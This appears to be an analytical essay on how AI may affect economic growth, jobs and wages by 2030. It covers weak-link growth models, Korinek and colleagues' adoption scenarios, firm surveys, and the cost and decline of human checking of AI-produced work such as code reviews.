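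The equations lead to infinite income, but land and energy would run short long before then. The model's timing is more useful. Even in the extreme case, income growth takes more than 30 years to explode, because it can't take off until machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. That case also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the average of the past 150 years.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If tasks that earn 5 percent of income always need a person, making the other 95 percent free would raise output 20-fold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and 3.6-fold at 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection. This is an extreme version of Baumol's cost disease, in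 which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes instead. Under the historical calibration, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so for a long time economists could not tell from the data which one the economy was on.

The model also has a tipping point. Growth explodes when a measure of how strongly it feeds on itself exceeds one. Jones and Tonetti put this measure at 0.95 for the historical calibration and 2.06 for the computer one. Under their approximate formula, raising the elasticity alone from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the historical figure to about 1.3. The January draft already had the historical figure above one. The model's prediction of slow growth over the next few decades, which appears in both drafts, is therefore more secure than any conclusion about whether the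 historical pattern eventually leads to an explosion.

### Whether people remain the weak link

Coey (2026) makes the most useful critique in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, pointing out that a growth economist would have recognised every part of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at whatever holds them back, because that is most profitable.

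In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with the data they gather in use. When tasks are complements, automation spreads quickly enough to overcome Baumol's cost disease, and machines eventually do everything. This result describes the long-run limit, with no date for reaching it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

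Companies have always had a financial incentive to mechanise slow, expensive tasks, and the historical automation rate already includes their efforts to do so. The objection therefore works only if AI makes research better at solving the problems companies use it for. That may well be happening, but the incentive alone isn't evidence of it.

Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker, separate from both capital and people, whose numbers grow with investment. This would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. But in the formula, a new kind of worker helps only with the tasks it can do. A billion digital lawyers would make legal research abundant but would not increase the number of electricians. If digital workers could do every task, the share *x* would be 1 and there would be no limit. How strong this objection is therefore depends on which tasks AI will be able to do.

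Coey also points out that people and machines often do a task together. The model treats them as perfect substitutes within each task, so better machines never help people with the tasks they still do. If AI helps an electrician diagnose faults faster, it raises productivity in the weak link itself. By the formula, output would double if AI doubled what people achieve in all the remaining tasks, compared with a 1.6-fold gain from making all cognitive work free. Nobody has shown that AI can do this for manual and personal work in general, but it seems the most likely way for output to exceed the weak-link estimates without robots.

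Bayesian Investor, an investment blog whose author heard Jones speak in 2026, focuses mainly on robots. The author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity would not matter much because people would no longer be the weak links, though energy might be.

Jones and Tonetti would accept the reasoning, since growth also explodes in their own full-automation case, but they disagree about the date. They expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA's 2005 contest for driverless vehicles. This is weak evidence about robots in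 the 2030s, because it concerns one technology that was mostly developed before today's general-purpose models. But a date of 2030 leaves very little time to build the robots, let alone deploy them on every building site and in every nursing home.

Both Coey and the blogger object that the numbers predate recent AI. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. Jones's essay itself notes that AI has advanced quickly, with METR's time horizon for software tasks rising from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in mid-2024 and 12 hours in mid-2026. An automation rate estimated over 70 years may be a poor guide to the next ten, and the computer-industry calibration is meant to cover this possibility. The elasticity will probably change less than the automation rate, because it depends partly on what buyers want. A client who needs advice as well as contract review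 will still need both when the review is free.

Jones's essay gives a reason to be cautious about predicting a break from past growth. American income per person grew at about 2 percent a year over the 150 years that brought electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. One explanation is that new ideas keep getting harder to find, and each great invention only kept growth from slowing. AI might do the same, although Jones thinks faster growth is distinctly possible.

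Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but doubt that double-digit growth will soon follow. They argue that it requires fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the things that AI makes cheap, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks, and explosive technical progress from automated research. The spending condition is the elasticity dispute in another form. If people spend less on whatever becomes cheap, even very fast growth in those products adds little to GDP. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

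## Three scenarios for 2030 and the speed at which AI is put to use

The weak-link formula gives the gain once cognitive work has become free, however long that takes. How much of the gain arrives by 2030 depends on how soon people put AI to work. The fullest treatment of this question is a September 2026 working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The Anthropic Institute published it, and some of its measurements come from Anthropic's customers.

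### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Capability is what AI can do when somebody tries it. Exposure is the share of tasks that this capability could affect. Diffusion is how often people use AI for those tasks, and the gain per use is how much cheaper AI makes a task each time.

Contract review is a quarter of the law office's work, so software that can do it gives an exposure of 25 percent. If each review by software costs 36 percent less than before, the gain is 0.45, measured as a natural logarithm.

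*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. Researchers also define exposure differently. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, while Korinek and colleagues count task by task.

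Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, with 22 percent affected in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. They base these figures on records of what people use Claude, Anthropic's model, for at work. Their values for 2030 are based instead on ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly speed up, so part of the rise they assume may come from the change in measurement.

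The 10 percent figure for diffusion is a judgement. About 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but on few tasks and only some of the time. The gain per use starts at 0.30 to 0.45, based on workplace trials and leading firms. That is about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude.

On these figures, AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (14 percent times 10 percent) and had raised TFP by roughly 0.3 percent.

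### The middle case, step by step

Korinek and colleagues call their scenarios modest, substantial and extreme change. In the substantial or middle case, AI affects 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2030, and people use it on 40 percent of the occasions when they could. It then performs 12 percent of the economy's work. With a gain of 0.45 on each occasion, the cost of the work that labour used to do falls by about 5.4 percent on average. Labour's work accounts for 60 percent of all costs, so the gain in TFP is

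0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent, because the shortcut slightly overstates large gains.

GDP, however, rises by 8.3 percent. When software takes over a task, the firm buys or rents the software and the computers that run it, while the worker moves to another job. The economy ends up with more capital and nearly as many people at work. In the middle case the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital earns about 40 percent of income, this adds about 5 percent to GDP, more than the productivity gain.

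The GDP figure therefore depends on investors supplying the extra capital within three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues think this is reasonable because firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money worldwide. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would rise by 6.4 percent, and owners of capital would keep more of the gain. Faster research contributes very little by 2030 in any scenario.

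### What the three scenarios give

The table shows the assumptions for the start of 2030 and what follows from them. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are relative to the same economy without AI, except those for cognitive employment, which Korinek and colleagues compare with mid-2026.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
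| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per use (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
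| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest case, the gain in GDP equals ten months of ordinary growth, spread over several years. In the substantial case, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent it reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme case has no precedent in American history, because the economy would grow at 15 percent while unemployment exceeded its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis, which was just under 10 percent.

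Unemployment rises because AI affects only cognitive occupations, and people who lose those jobs mostly have to find work in other occupations. In normal times, about one job-finder in seven moves between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues assume this move is harder in the substantial and extreme scenarios, because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once and retraining, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time. They have no direct evidence of how much harder it would be, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure it.

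How far wages fall depends on how quickly employers cut them. Korinek and colleagues assume that in a year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme case, cognitive pay would fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, pay would end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The model therefore gives much stronger evidence that cognitive workers would lose in the extreme case than it does about whether they would lose through lower pay or unemployment.

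### Which assumption matters most

Because the scenarios change every assumption together, they do not show how much each one affects the results. The next table starts from the middle case and moves one assumption at a time to its modest or extreme value. The figures come from the paper's closed-form solution, in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately. Under this solution, the middle case raises GDP by 8.9 percent and average wages by 1.7 percent.

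| Assumption changed | GDP, modest value | GDP, extreme value | Average wage, modest value | Average wage, extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (20% or 50%) | +5.8% | +15.5% | +1.2% | +2.7% |
| Diffusion (20% or 60%) | +4.3% | +13.8% | +0.9% | +2.5% |
| Gain per use (0.30 or 0.80) | +7.8% | +11.1% | +0.1% | +5.1% |
| Automation share (50% or 90%) | +7.4% | +9.8% | +2.6% | +1.2% |
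| New tasks per automated task (0.5 or 0) | +6.9% | +10.9% | +2.9% | +0.5% |

The number of affected tasks and the diffusion of AI matter most for GDP. Wages depend most on the gain per use because, as in the law office, AI that is only slightly cheaper than people saves too little to raise anyone's pay.

The model uses only the product of exposure and diffusion, so an economy in which AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it 24 percent of the time would have the same results as the middle case. If everything in the extreme scenario came true except that diffusion stayed at 20 percent, and displaced workers found jobs at once, the GDP gain would be about 12 percent, compared with 43 percent if diffusion reached 60 percent. The paper's own figure for the extreme scenario is 32 percent rather than 43 because many displaced workers are still unemployed. Very capable AI could therefore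 arrive as early as optimists expect and still leave the economy of 2030 looking fairly ordinary.

In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that AI will keep improving very fast but will reach the economy more slowly than people think. NPR also reports that AI experts generally expect faster adoption than economists do.

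None of the scenarios assumes nearly free AI. A gain of 0.80 means that the work costs 45 percent of what it did before, so even in the extreme case AI costs almost half as much as a professional. If AI's share of the work in the middle case cost nothing, the same solution would give a GDP gain of about 24 percent instead of 8.9 percent, but AI would still be doing only 12 percent of the economy's work.

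### What Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had the polling firm Morning Consult ask 10,980 American adults about the same assumptions. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also predicted how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

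| | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects in 2030 | 44% | 20% to 59% | 30% |
| Diffusion in 2030 | 40% | 22% to 61% | 40% |
| Gain per use | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Automation share | 47% | 25% to 65% | 75% |

Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers. The median result for 2030 was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and only 3,259 answered all the questions needed for the calculation.

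The estimate of AI capability is less certain than the median suggests. The typical respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight listed tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues translate into 71 percent of knowledge work. When they asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 percent of working hours. Applied to all cognitive work, that would be about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, below even the modest scenario. People may underrate AI in the work they know best or overrate it in work they know only from outside, and the survey data can't show which.

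The answers on time saved also split sharply. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. A survey of the public is weak evidence of what will happen, but it shows that the substantial scenario is not a fringe view.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, job losses cannot cause further job losses. In a real slump, laid-off workers spend less, shops and landlords lose income, and other people lose their jobs. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, calls this the Karl Marx question: if AI brings mass unemployment, who will buy what it produces? He reports that share prices dropped after Citrini Research, a small firm of financial analysts, published a fictional account of such a collapse in February 2026. Storm doubts that AI will displace enough people for this to happen. The omission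 is still serious for the extreme scenario, where the figure of 12 percent unemployment could be too low. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building datacentres, which would reduce unemployment.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The 34 percent rise in other workers' wages in the extreme case depends on this omission. Electricians and nurses become scarce because nothing else can do their work, and capable robots would make them less scarce.

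The model has only two groups of workers, and everyone in a group earns the same. A software engineer who retrains as an electrician therefore starts on an electrician's full wage in the model, whereas people who change occupation after losing a job usually take a pay cut. The costs to individuals are probably larger than the model's averages.

Several economists read a draft, and Anthropic published their unresolved objections alongside its interactive version of the model. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, adds that the scenarios leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to datacentres or demands to pause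 AI development. These would slow the spread of AI.

### Acemoglu's smaller number

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used the same shortcut to get from tasks to TFP, and concluded that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Acemoglu's estimates that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. MIT Sloan rounds this to 5 percent and puts the gain in GDP at about 1 percent. For 4.6 percent of tasks to raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent, AI must cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14 percent on average.

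The modest scenario gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate, with AI doing 4 percent of the work. The two differ mainly in speed, because the modest scenario reaches its gain by 2030, while Acemoglu allowed ten years.

The 23 percent figure is the most open to challenge. It comes from research on computer vision, where the cost of building and running a system for each workplace made most automation unprofitable. The price of a given level of AI capability has since fallen many times over, and general-purpose models need much less custom building. If firms found it worthwhile to automate all the exposed tasks at the same average saving, Acemoglu's method would give about 2.9 percent, close to the substantial scenario. His low estimate therefore depends partly on the assumption that AI stays expensive. However, the full cost of using AI includes checking and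 integration, and those costs have not fallen nearly as fast.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a different objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. Acemoglu himself says that his result holds as long as AI works by cutting the cost of existing tasks. If AI mainly produces new goods or speeds up science, his calculation misses those effects.

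### How many firms use AI

Between 17 and 20 percent of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis study, gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It used to ask whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services and now asks whether they use it in any business function.

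The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much each one uses it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special supplement to the Census survey and found that most firms using AI applied it to three or fewer tasks. Two thirds used it to help workers with their tasks, and only 2 percent had cut jobs. Larger firms were more likely to use AI, so the 18 percent of firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers.

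Surveys of workers give a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick and colleagues) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half do.

Executives report the highest rate of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 percent said their firm used AI. In the United States it was 78 percent, more than four times the Census figure. Some of the gap arises because executives could tick any of several technologies, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41 percent of firms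 used language models to write text. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

In the same survey, 89 percent of firms reported no change in productivity from AI over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no change in employment. The average gain in productivity, measured as sales per employee, was 0.29 percent.

People often misquote this result. Storm, for example, writes that around 80 percent of firms actively using generative AI report no measurable impact, but the paper's percentages cover all the firms surveyed, including the 31 percent that do not use AI. The 80 percent probably comes from another version of *Firm Data on AI*, which says that more than 80 percent of firms saw no impact on either employment or productivity. If the 11 percent of firms that reported a productivity effect all use AI, they make up about 16 percent of AI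 users, and the other 84 percent reported no productivity effect. Storm's number is therefore about right, although the paper does not report it.

### Small effects or an early stage

Storm takes the survey as a sign that AI's effects are small and will stay small. He argues that AI creates work as well as saving it, because people have to supervise the tools and correct their errors, and that the net gains will soon dwindle. In the model's terms, he thinks the gain per use is low. Another explanation is that the gain per use is decent but people still use AI on too few occasions for it to show.

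The executives' answers cannot separate how much firms use AI from how much they gain per use, because a firm sees only the product of the two. If firms use AI more widely than the Census survey suggests, the gain per use must be smaller to produce the same 0.29 percent. The answers do rule out a large effect of AI on most firms by the end of 2025.

The small effects reported so far do not rule out any of the three scenarios. All three assume that AI has raised TFP by about 0.3 percent by mid-2026, and almost all the divergence between them comes after 2027. The executives' figure of 0.29 percent is similar, but the comparison is only approximate because their figure measures sales per employee, not TFP.

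Some evidence supports the early-stage reading. Reported productivity gains in British firms were 0.8 percent in information and communications and 0.5 percent in professional and scientific services, which are among the sectors best placed to use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which deployed AI in their business functions and invested in it tended to have lower employment. After accounting for this, they found no such link for use by individual workers. These results fit the view that large effects come when firms reorganise around AI, which few have done. However, the link with lower employment is a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking may have been keener to invest.

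Executives expect somewhat larger effects over the next three years. On average they forecast a 1.4 percent gain in productivity (2.25 percent among American executives) and a 0.7 percent fall in employment, though 60 percent expect no productivity effect at all. For comparison, at the start of 2029 the American economy would be about 1 percent larger than without AI in the modest scenario and between 4 and 5 percent larger in the substantial one. The executives have predicted their firms' sales and hiring well in the past, but they have never had to predict the effects of a technology that changes this fast.

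Past technologies suggest that AI will spread slowly. The Economic Innovation Group notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78 percent of capacity. People who expect large effects from AI often cite such cases to explain why little has happened yet, but the same cases make it harder to believe that diffusion will reach 40 or 60 percent by 2030.

One way to compare how fast technologies spread is to measure the annual growth in the ratio of use to non-use. Electricity supplied 9 percent of American manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929, so its ratio grew about 13 percent a year. For AI to reach the modest scenario's 20 percent by 2030, its ratio must grow 26 percent a year. The substantial scenario requires 67 percent a year, and in the extreme scenario the ratio more than doubles every year. Even in the modest scenario, AI spreads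 about twice as fast by this measure as electricity did in factories.

That is more plausible than it sounds, because a firm can start using a language model without rebuilding its factory. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to about 21 percent in roughly five months, and the share of British firms in the executive survey rose from 61 to 71 percent in about nine. On the same measure, these increases amount to annual rates of around 60 and 80 percent, about what the substantial scenario needs. The American rate is uncertain because it rests on a few months of a survey whose results move by a point or two between rounds.

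A more basic weakness is that both figures count firms that use AI, regardless of how much they use it. An office that asks a chatbot to polish one letter a month counts the same as one that has handed all its contract reviews to AI, and moving from light use to full reliance is likely to take much longer than signing up.

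## The cost of checking AI's work

An office that asks a chatbot to polish one letter will read the letter before sending it, but an office that hands all its contract reviews to AI has to decide how many of them a lawyer will still read. Falling token prices do not make the lawyer's time cheaper.

### Verification, review and liability

Verifying a piece of work means establishing that it is correct and fit for its purpose. This is a separate job from producing the work, which software may do in seconds. Reviewing means looking the work over, which may establish very little. A partner who skims a forty-page lease and signs it off has reviewed it but not verified it. Bearing liability means paying if the work turns out to be wrong, which an insurer can do without reading the lease.

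A lawyer who drafts a lease by hand usually does all of this together, for a single fee. When AI produces the draft, the office has to decide who does the rest.

### Two costs and two thresholds

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu give formulas for the two costs on which their theory rests. The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves it. The cost to verify is

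checker's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ checker's experience

A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, reports some mistakes within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait ten years to learn that an investment was bad. The formula uses this waiting time rather than the hours spent checking because the checker is responsible for the work until any mistakes become known. Long-range work is therefore expensive to verify almost by definition. Experts can lower the cost by foreseeing problems, but they also charge more. If a partner checks contracts twice as fast as a junior lawyer but earns three times the wage, the partner's check costs 50 percent more.

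A firm gains from automating a task when automation costs less than the wage. It can afford to have people verify the result when verification costs less than the verification budget, the most the firm will pay to be sure the result is right. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones. The zone names come from the paper, and the examples are illustrations.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
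|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: entering invoices in a ledger that has to balance | Runaway risk zone: writing a program so long that nobody will read it |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: persuading two hostile parties to sign a settlement | Pure tacit zone: choosing which new company to back |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose AI is cheaper than people on 60 tasks in every 100, and people can afford to check 50. The gap is then 10 percentage points. But some of those 50 may be tasks that AI can't yet do cheaply. If only 35 tasks meet both conditions, firms will want to automate 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the danger comes from the number of such tasks, and that the gap can be negative.

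They expect the gap to widen, because computing power keeps growing while experience takes years to build and may shrink if firms stop training beginners. Their paper is theoretical, and this conclusion follows largely from what they assume about the two costs. They also count any check that a machine can run, such as an automatic test of a program, as part of producing the work. By their definition, verification includes only the checks that need a person, so better automatic checks could never show that verification had become cheap. It would be more useful to measure how much work still needs a person's check, and whether that amount is shrinking.

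### When delegation pays

Handing a task to AI pays when

running cost + checking cost + (error rate × loss per error) < cost of a person doing it

where the person's cost includes the person's own mistakes.

In some tasks, little can go wrong. For example, a lawyer in the hypothetical office writes a note for the file after each phone call, which takes 12 minutes and costs £10. AI writes the note for 20p. One AI note in 20 contains a mistake that costs £20 to fix, an average of £1 per note, so the total cost is £1.20 per note. A six-minute check would cost £5 and save at most £1, so the office should let AI write the notes and not check them.

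Another example is the contract for the sale of a business. A lawyer spends ten hours on it, which costs £500, and makes a serious mistake in one in 100 contracts. Such a mistake costs £100,000. AI does the same work for £5 but makes a serious mistake in one in 20 contracts. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

| Who does the work | Work and checking | Serious mistakes | Total if the office pays for every mistake | Total if the office's liability stops at £2,000 |
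|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | £500 | 1% | £1,500 | £520 |
| AI, unchecked | £5 | 5% | £5,005 | £105 |
| AI, with a two-hour check | £105 | 2% | £2,105 | £145 |
| AI, with an eight-hour check | £405 | 1% | £1,405 | £425 |

If the office pays for every mistake, AI is worth using only with the eight-hour check, which leaves a saving of £95, about 6 percent. Although the AI costs only 1 percent as much as the lawyer, it barely reduces the cost of the job, because nearly all the remaining cost is checking and risk.

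If more reliable AI made serious mistakes in fewer than 1.4 percent of contracts, using its work unchecked would be cheaper than paying for the eight-hour check. But the office would first need evidence that the rate was that low. To be 95 percent confident, it would have to check more than 210 contracts in a row without finding a serious mistake, which would cost about £85,000 at £400 each. A small office would not do this, but a software supplier with thousands of such offices as customers could, though it would have to repeat the test for each new model. Verification could therefore become much cheaper per contract even if each check still cost £400, provided that the contracts were standard enough for one sample to represent the rest.

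The last column shows why a firm may prefer not to check. If the office's terms limit its liability to £2,000, unchecked AI is its cheapest choice, at £105. The client then bears an expected £4,900 in uncompensated losses, compared with £980 when a lawyer does the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a harm to people outside the decision). In their model it equals the amount of AI work, times the share that nobody verifies, times the degree to which AI departs from what people wanted. If AI does 1,000 jobs, nobody verifies 30 percent of them, and one unverified job in ten is wrong, then 30 bad jobs go out undetected.

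Competition makes this worse when clients can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because firms that check have higher costs but can't charge more. Checking also produces tools and precedents that other firms use for free, so each firm checks less than would be best for everyone. The argument is weaker in fields where failure costs the firm heavily. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves expect health care, finance and defence to keep paying for expert checkers.

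### Checks that need no person

Formal verification is the strongest argument against the idea that human capacity limits checking. A programmer states a property that a program must have, such as never reading memory that it shouldn't, and someone writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The same approach works for mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify by hand, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, whereas a computer can check a version written in a formal language.

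The obstacle to formal verification, which proves that software meets its specification, has been the labour of writing proofs. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the developers of the verification language Dafny, gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Dafny's developers have proposed a tool that uses language models to add the hints their verifier needs when it can't finish a proof alone. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. If that happens, the amount of verification people can do will depend mostly on computing power instead of the number of experts available.

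Even if proofs cost little to produce, people would still have to decide which properties are worth proving and check that the program does what its users need. A proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, for example, is a strong guarantee against one kind of failure, but it doesn't show that the program meets those needs.

Automatic tests are more common than proofs but give weaker guarantees. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected many AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The tests checked whether the repairs worked, but maintainers also care about things like code quality and a project's own standards. METR does not see this as a fixed limit on AI, because the models had only one attempt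 and better instructions might solve much of the problem. The maintainers were also strict with the reference solutions METR used to scale its results, accepting only 68 percent of them.

### When code outran its reviewers

Software companies already produce a lot of work with AI, so they are the best place to see what happens to human checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

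Output per developer had roughly doubled after ten months. He et al. estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, the full increase, because part of the rise reached everyone at once and could have had other causes. The company gave its staff unlimited AI budgets, and the researchers regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table shows how the company handled the extra load.

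| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Most of the other human reviews were approvals with no written comment. If the total grew 3.1-fold while the share with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, the number with a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, hardly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The company had strong reason to get more careful checking from each reviewer but did not manage to, which supports the claim that this capacity is hard to stretch.

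Yet the limit on human checking did not limit output. The company let AI do more of the reviewing, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since these measures miss service failures, defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain. Only a longer record could show whether the company skipped checks it needed or had been checking more than necessary.

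Code in open-source projects is also receiving less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in public projects for AI research and development. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for most of it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of change, including those with no trace of AI, so the decline cannot be blamed on AI-written code alone.

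*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of AI's effect on coding carries through to finished products. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers observed a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool recorded 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases. For agents that work alongside the developer, the gains fell more steeply, from 741 percent more lines of code to 65 percent more pull requests (proposed changes) and 20 percent more releases.

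Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human work at the next. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and it is rare direct evidence for the weak-link account.

It is less clear how much of the shortfall is due to checking. Between writing code and publishing a product, developers also test, polish and work out what customers want. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some of the bottlenecks are mechanical jobs that AI does badly. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases misses. Demand may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did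 not rise in any of them. The study is strong evidence that the stages done by humans hold back output, but only moderate evidence that checking is the stage responsible.

### Work that resists checking

Proofs and tests both need someone to write down in advance what counts as right, and for much professional and scientific work nobody can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including models that led general tests of agents.

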